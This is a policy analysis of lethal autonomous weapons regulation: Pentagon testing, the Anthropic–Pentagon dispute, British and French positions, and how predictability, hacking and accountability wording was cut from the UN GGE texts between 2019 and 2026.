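The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would address one of the main weaknesses of the risk matrix, the lack of data on rare accidents. If a serious accident happens once in 10,000 missions and there are 50 near misses for every accident, then 1,000 missions will probably produce no accidents but about five near misses. Analysts could learn from those five if crews notice and report them.

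The draft relies heavily on DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, to confirm that the weapons work against real enemies. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted both, the office would have to do more checks with far fewer people.

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use autonomous weapons more widely. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan for a new military command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones it lists include nominating a commander and consulting Congress, but not issuing the overdue directive.

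### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also refuse a use that the government would allow. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, and its tools have been used in operations against Iran. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute. NDTV reports that the company insisted the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

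Anthropic explicitly based its position partly on reliability. It also objected to the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, which would be objectionable even if the models never made a mistake. If Anthropic insists on a human decision because the models make errors, better models might eventually remove that objection, but no test result would remove it if the company thinks a human should decide in any case.

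The word "yet" suggests that reliability mattered a good deal, but it doesn't specify how much reliability would be enough. A useful standard would state the weapon, the conditions and the acceptable rate of wrong strikes.

The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that is true, the Pentagon and Anthropic may disagree more about who should decide on future uses than about current ones. Neither is an independent tester, but Anthropic is better placed to judge its own models, while the Pentagon knows more about the missions and is accountable to elected officials.

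The June memorandum may make suppliers more reluctant to refuse. According to Crowell & Moring, the memorandum directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. A government may choose its suppliers, but a company that fears losing all its contracts has less reason to tell officials that its product is unsuitable for one contract.

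### Britain and France

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase about human judgement, this does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack. The reported proposal to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets is based on an analysis of one vulnerability, the radio link. Public reports include no comparable evidence on error rates.

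Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it would still have to review such weapons under Article 36. Its safety managers work to the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. If they applied this to people in the search area, they would have to ask why the example weapon doesn't require human approval when the radio link works, even if they considered five wrong strikes tolerable. American officials, by contrast, could stop reducing the risk once it reached "acceptable levels".

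France's Defence Ethics Committee took a different approach in April 2021. It rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined partly by their ability to change their own operating rules, but accepted lethal weapons with more limited autonomy. The example weapon does not change its rules in flight, so it would probably be permitted, subject to conditions on human command and control. This approach addresses one serious source of unpredictability, but it could still permit a weapon that hits the wrong vehicle in more than half its strikes.

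The committee gave detailed reasons for its conclusion, including the risk that commanders would lose control. But the French armed forces minister, Florence Parly, had rejected fully autonomous weapons in a 2019 speech, before the committee existed. The committee's analysis therefore did not create the French position, though it may have made that position clearer and easier to apply.

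## How the three risks entered arms-control texts

Arms-control negotiators have treated the three risks unequally. Accountability appears in every main text from the GGE since 2019. Hacking appeared in 2019 but was gone by the end of 2025. Predictability went in and out of the drafts until states removed it at the end of the talks in September 2026.

None of these texts is legally binding. They matter because diplomats tend to build treaties from wording they have already agreed on, and a term is easier to keep than to restore after it has been dropped.

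### From the guiding principles to the final report

In 2019, the GGE agreed 11 guiding principles, which the parties to the CCW then endorsed. The principles address accountability and vulnerability but do not mention predictability. One is that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. Another is that states developing or buying autonomous weapons should consider physical security, cybersecurity against "hacking or data spoofing", and the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapons. Spoofing means feeding a system false data, such as the false navigation signals that could send the example weapon's munitions to the wrong village. A third principle is that risk assessments should be part of design, testing and deployment.

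In May 2021, the ICRC made predictability central to its position on autonomous weapons. It recommended banning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, banning those that target people, and placing limits on the rest. The GGE had treated risk as something to assess and reduce, but the ICRC argued that some weapons are too unpredictable to use at all.

China proposed a much narrower ban in a July 2022 working paper, which listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of the conditions or the target, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The last is a form of unpredictability. If a weapon must have all five, which seems to be the intended reading, the example weapon is acceptable. It is lethal, and beyond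 radio range nobody can intervene or stop it, but it is meant to distinguish launchers from lorries and does not learn in flight. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five criteria, so the ban would restrict them little.

| Text | Unpredictability | Vulnerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE guiding principles, 2019 | Only general risk assessments | Cybersecurity against "hacking or data spoofing" | Stays with humans |
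| ICRC position, 2021 | Ban on unpredictable weapons | No recommendation | No separate recommendation |
| China's criteria, 2022 | Learning beyond human expectations | No criterion | No criterion |
| GGE text, December 2025 | Ban on use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | No mention of hacking or spoofing | Stays with states and individuals; states must investigate incidents |
| GGE final report, September 2026 | People must be able to understand the expected effects; the ban is gone | None in the chair's summary | Stays with humans; traceability is gone |

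### "Cannot be anticipated and limited"

The most important sentence about risk in the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS prohibits the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited". It ends "as required by IHL [international humanitarian law] in the circumstances of their use".

Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. An earlier GGE chair's summary, quoted in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, also called it unlawful to use weapons "with effects that cannot be limited in accordance with IHL". The newer wording adds that the user must be able to anticipate the effects, which brings the ICRC's concern about unpredictability into a sentence based on existing law.

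The ban's wording about circumstances makes it depend on the mission as well as the weapon, so the same munitions could be legal over a desert and illegal over a town. The table applies the ban to three missions with the example weapon, on the natural reading that a commander must be able to both anticipate and limit the effects.

| Mission | Can the commander anticipate the effects? | Can the commander limit them? |
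|---|---|---|
| The original area, with accurate test results | Yes, about five wrong strikes | Yes, to 12 strikes inside the area |
| A town full of vehicle types that nobody has tested | No | Only to 12 strikes inside the town |
| An area where the enemy is likely to send false navigation signals | No | Not to the approved area |

The ban would cover the second and third missions. The first is harder to classify because the weapon is wrong more than half the time, but predictably. A government could argue that this mission passes the test and that only the separate rules on distinction and proportionality count against it. A stricter lawyer could reply that the commander has not limited the effects "as required by IHL" if most of the strikes will hit the wrong vehicles. The sentence does not specify an error rate that would settle the argument.

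Under the December text, states should also ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate the weapons' effects, partly by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The commander therefore needs to know about the cranes, even if an engineer at the factory already does.

The first draft of the group's final report, which the chair circulated in July 2026, still contained the sentence. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it, arguing that it put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. States did not keep it, and at a preparatory meeting a week after the talks, the ICRC said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had found broad support but was left out of the final text. According to the automatic transcript of that meeting,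 the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the report did not even recognise this part of existing law.

The remaining requirement is weaker. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the same meeting that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood". The word "can" was a deliberate change. When he introduced a revised draft on 3 September, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states should instead ensure that it is possible. Suppose a test report on the example weapon correctly warns of five wrong strikes, but the commander never opens it. The commander has not understood the effects, although anyone who read the report could have.

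By July, the chair's draft no longer contained another safeguard against unpredictable targets. The ICRC wanted states to use autonomous weapons only against military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and radars, and not against a bus that soldiers are using temporarily. The ICRC traced this restriction to earlier versions of the chair's text, including the December one, although the December wording was simply "military objects". The example weapon would have complied with the restriction anyway, since it targets air-defence vehicles, but a munition that targets lorries would not.

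### Where hacking and spoofing went

The December 2025 text mentions neither hacking nor spoofing. The closest it comes is a recommendation to test weapons with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", which could include enemy jamming if the testers choose to simulate it. It also calls on states to make sure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, but this measure concerns the weapon's software, not intruders.

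The ban on unforeseeable effects could have covered some attacks indirectly. A commander who learns from intelligence reports that the enemy is broadcasting false navigation signals knows that the munitions may leave the approved area. The ban would have done less about the maintenance connection with a default password, because a commander who has never heard of the weakness has no reason to doubt the expected effects. The 2019 principle is more useful here because it applies when states develop or buy the weapon and can still change the password.

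The final report probably does not fill this gap. Neither the chair's summary nor the published complaints about cuts to the report mention hacking or spoofing. Several delegations listed in detail the cuts they regretted, so if the subject had been in the last drafts, someone would probably have noted its removal. Armenia complained on 3 September that the revised draft omitted the risks of transferring these weapons and of their diversion into the wrong hands. Those risks belonged to the same guiding principle as hacking, which suggests the drafters had dropped the whole principle.

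States may have thought the rule unnecessary because every army already wants to keep hackers out of its weapons. But in the American audits, testers found serious weaknesses in nearly every major system they examined, which is good reason to doubt that wanting this is enough. The 2019 principles remain a separate text, and India described the 2026 report as building on them. A state that wants to raise hacking again can therefore cite wording that every party has already accepted.

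### Four words in six drafts

Negotiators argued for two years over whether autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

| Date | Draft | The four words |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Chair's rolling text | Present |
| 18 December 2025 | Chair's rolling text | Absent |
| 5 June 2026 | Chair's rolling text | At least three present |
| 7 July 2026 | First draft of the final report | Present |
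| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft | Still present in some form |
| 4 September 2026 | Final report | Absent |

The first row is based on a briefing note in which the campaign group Article 36 (2025) counted all four among the text's core elements. The version of the text then in circulation dated from 26 November 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

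By December 2025, the chair had removed from the rolling text a passage under which states would "ensure the effects of LAWS are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the users. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked him to restore it. Human Rights Watch considered these qualities essential to meaningful human control. Brazil later claimed that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every previous version of the rolling text, but they were missing from the December version.

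The words returned in the summer. Ireland recalled that the chair's text of 5 June recognised the need for predictability, reliability and traceability. The July draft, CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1, contained all four words in a subparagraph that the ICRC cites as 39(c). States were cutting this draft in September, so comparing the final report only with the December text will not show what they removed.

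The earlier passage was about the weapon's effects, while the ICRC describes the July version as applying to the weapon's operation and functioning. A munition can function exactly as it did in tests and still have effects that nobody foresaw, for example if it strikes an air-defence vehicle that has broken down beside a field hospital. The July draft therefore needed both the ban, to cover effects, and the four words, to cover how the weapon operates.

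### The last three days

States debated the four words in public on 2 September. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability "cornerstones" of compliance with the law. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of these weapons than most states, argued that the passage was "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user must want a reliable and predictable system.

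Australia, Singapore, France, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the requirement that weapons be predictable, but wanted to soften it by adding a word such as "adequately" or "sufficiently" before "predictable". Read literally, the unqualified requirement might rule out every weapon, since none is perfectly predictable. The qualifier would leave each government to decide for itself how much predictability is adequate. Singapore noted that some delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, were already asking what standard the text required.

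The chair circulated his revised draft the next morning. He kept the disputed passage, added an explanation of what the terms meant in this context, and removed a paragraph about manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons. He said that some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but that "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

The first reactions were encouraging. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, South Korea and Canada were ready to accept the draft, and Switzerland said it was already the minimum needed to move forward. Brazil called further dilution "untenable", and Belgium said states could not weaken the draft any more without upsetting its balance. Russia wanted more "fine-tuning", while the United States saw its main remaining task as making sure the draft described the law correctly.

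On Friday 4 September, the chair suspended the formal session, told delegates to return at 7.30 pm and asked them to "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention under which a meeting officially remains on its last day after midnight. The official date of adoption is therefore 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the talks ended in the early hours of the 5th.

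The fullest account of the closed talks comes from the Washington Post, which spoke to three people familiar with them and reviewed documents. According to the news agency IANS, which relayed the Post's account, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the report on the final day, after UN staff had switched off the cameras and civil society observers had left. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number many other countries had. The diplomats removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", along with a provision on ethical considerations. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the United Nations did not respond to the Post's requests for comment.

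Human Rights Watch adds that references to explainability and traceability were also removed, and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Norway and Cuba also reported the loss of all four ideas. The removal is therefore well established. The evidence about who insisted on it is good but less complete, because it comes from anonymous sources and a campaigning organisation. Austria said that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them.

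The Post reports that the delegates also deleted a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. This is puzzling because an autonomous weapon, by the group's own definition, identifies and attacks targets without human intervention, so requiring a person to check every target would have come close to banning all such weapons. The newspaper may be describing a milder provision. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the talks on 1 September, describes a paragraph under which a responsible chain of command would ensure that a human could assess compliance with the law and with ethical considerations.

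Another safeguard, on mission parameters, may have been dropped that evening. Before the chair suspended the session, Turkey put on record its interpretation of a subparagraph about human-authorised mission parameters. The following week, Norway listed human authorisation of significant changes to missions and targets among the measures missing from the report, and France said the report lacked limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

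### Why some states objected

Neither the United States nor Russia has publicly explained why it wanted these words removed. The closest thing to an official reason came from the chair, who said on 3 September that some delegations did not think the terms were agreed in humanitarian law or had a shared interpretation.

The American statement that day fits this objection. The United States wanted the report to state legal principles accurately and to clearly mark anything that was not one. It also pointed out that states belong to different treaties. This concern is reasonable, since a government that is not a party to Additional Protocol I may fear that a loosely worded report will later be used as evidence that it has accepted the protocol's rules. But it is a better argument for moving the four words into a list of recommended practices than for deleting them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09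 already calls for minimum thresholds of reliability, so American officials are unlikely to consider the idea meaningless.

Turkey, which has not joined the protocol either, stated its concerns more explicitly. It accepted the report on the understanding that "must" reflected only each state's existing obligations. It did not want the report to become the basis for a binding treaty, require constant human control, or oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

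At the preparatory meeting, Russia objected to new rules in general, saying that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions because existing law already applies in full. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. If Russia is right about these weapons, a reliability requirement should not be a great burden, since a weapon has to be reliable to reduce harm.

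The best reply to the legal objection came from Utrecht University, which spoke on 2 September for itself and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security. It accepted that humanitarian law does not list predictability as a separate requirement, but argued that the law already depends on it, because a commander who cannot foresee an attack's effects cannot judge whether civilian harm would be excessive or take precautions against it.

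Utrecht also accepted that the terms lacked settled meanings, and proposed putting their substance elsewhere in case states could not agree on the disputed passage. The ban on unforeseeable effects would cover predictability, and the paragraphs on testing and biased data would cover reliability. The requirement that people understand the expected effects already covered explainability. No provision covered traceability well, so Utrecht suggested that states keep records, such as operational logs, good enough to review what a weapon had done.

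This was a sensible fallback, but it depended on the rest of the text staying in. When the ban was also removed, the report lost both the word "predictable" and the sentence meant to serve the same purpose.

The British delegation objected more narrowly to "traceable". It said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, and that tracing how an AI system produced an output is so close to explaining it that the report could refer to explainability instead. The two are related, but the difference would matter in an investigation of the strike on the bus, because the replay test that can reveal tampering needs traceable records but no explanation.

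### How much came from risk analysis?

Much of the December text resembles the advice of risk analysts. It includes realistic testing, training, understandable screens, measures against automation bias, and limits on area, duration and the number of attacks. The GGE's mandate also required it to bring in technological as well as legal and military expertise, and the British delegation noted that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms. This is fairly good evidence that risk analysts gave the negotiators subjects and vocabulary, but it is not proof, because diplomats could have taken many of the same ideas from military doctrine.

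The final report kept the principle that accountability stays with humans, which was already in the 2019 text, but dropped most of the practical guidance for engineers and testers after it met political resistance. Ireland regretted the removal of legal reviews after modification, which would have applied, for example, to a weapon that its manufacturer retrains every month. The United States said that the group had needed more time to agree on when and how to review such changes. The ICRC concluded that the report mostly restates general principles and does not give developers and users the specific operational guidance they need.

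The testing provision shows the same tendency on a smaller scale. According to the ICRC's summary, the July draft called for tests in "realistic and variable" environments. By 2 September, the version under discussion included neither adjective. Australia and Mexico wanted realistic simulations restored, while Utrecht warned that without "variable" a state could test a weapon in a narrow range of conditions unlike those of its actual use. A manufacturer could then test the example weapon only on dry ground and still meet the recommendation, although the weapon's error rate is several times higher in snow.

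Some technical ideas survived. Norway said that the report highlights the need to mitigate bias and lists various other measures to reduce risk. But the strength of the evidence does not seem to have decided which ideas were kept. Cybersecurity was dropped, even though auditors have documented weaknesses in real weapons for years, and their findings are some of the strongest evidence for any of the three risks.

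The consensus rule explains more. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, or 55% of its 128 parties. A majority can put words into a draft, but any of the other 58 parties can block adoption until those words are removed. On Thursday, Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium had warned against further cuts, but by the end of the talks they had accepted a report with more of them. Otherwise, three years of work, including 30 days of formal meetings, would have ended with no agreed text.

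### The October vote and the November conference

In October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee decides by majority, so the five opponents could not block it. But its resolutions do not bind states, and it could not give the GGE a new mandate. Only the parties to the CCW could do that, by consensus, at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva the following month.

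States had incompatible aims. Brazil, Ireland and Mexico wanted a mandate to negotiate and rejected another round of discussion, while Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States expected the work to take several years, with more meetings and perhaps subgroups for particular legal and technical questions. China asked for a mandate acceptable to all. Singapore warned that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out of it.

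The compromise came after five days of talks. Anews reports that the GGE has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted states to finish negotiating one by the end of 2026.

The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. It again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, five years after first recommending one. Supporters of the ban can propose it to the group again, along with the four deleted words, but Russia and the United States can still block both.
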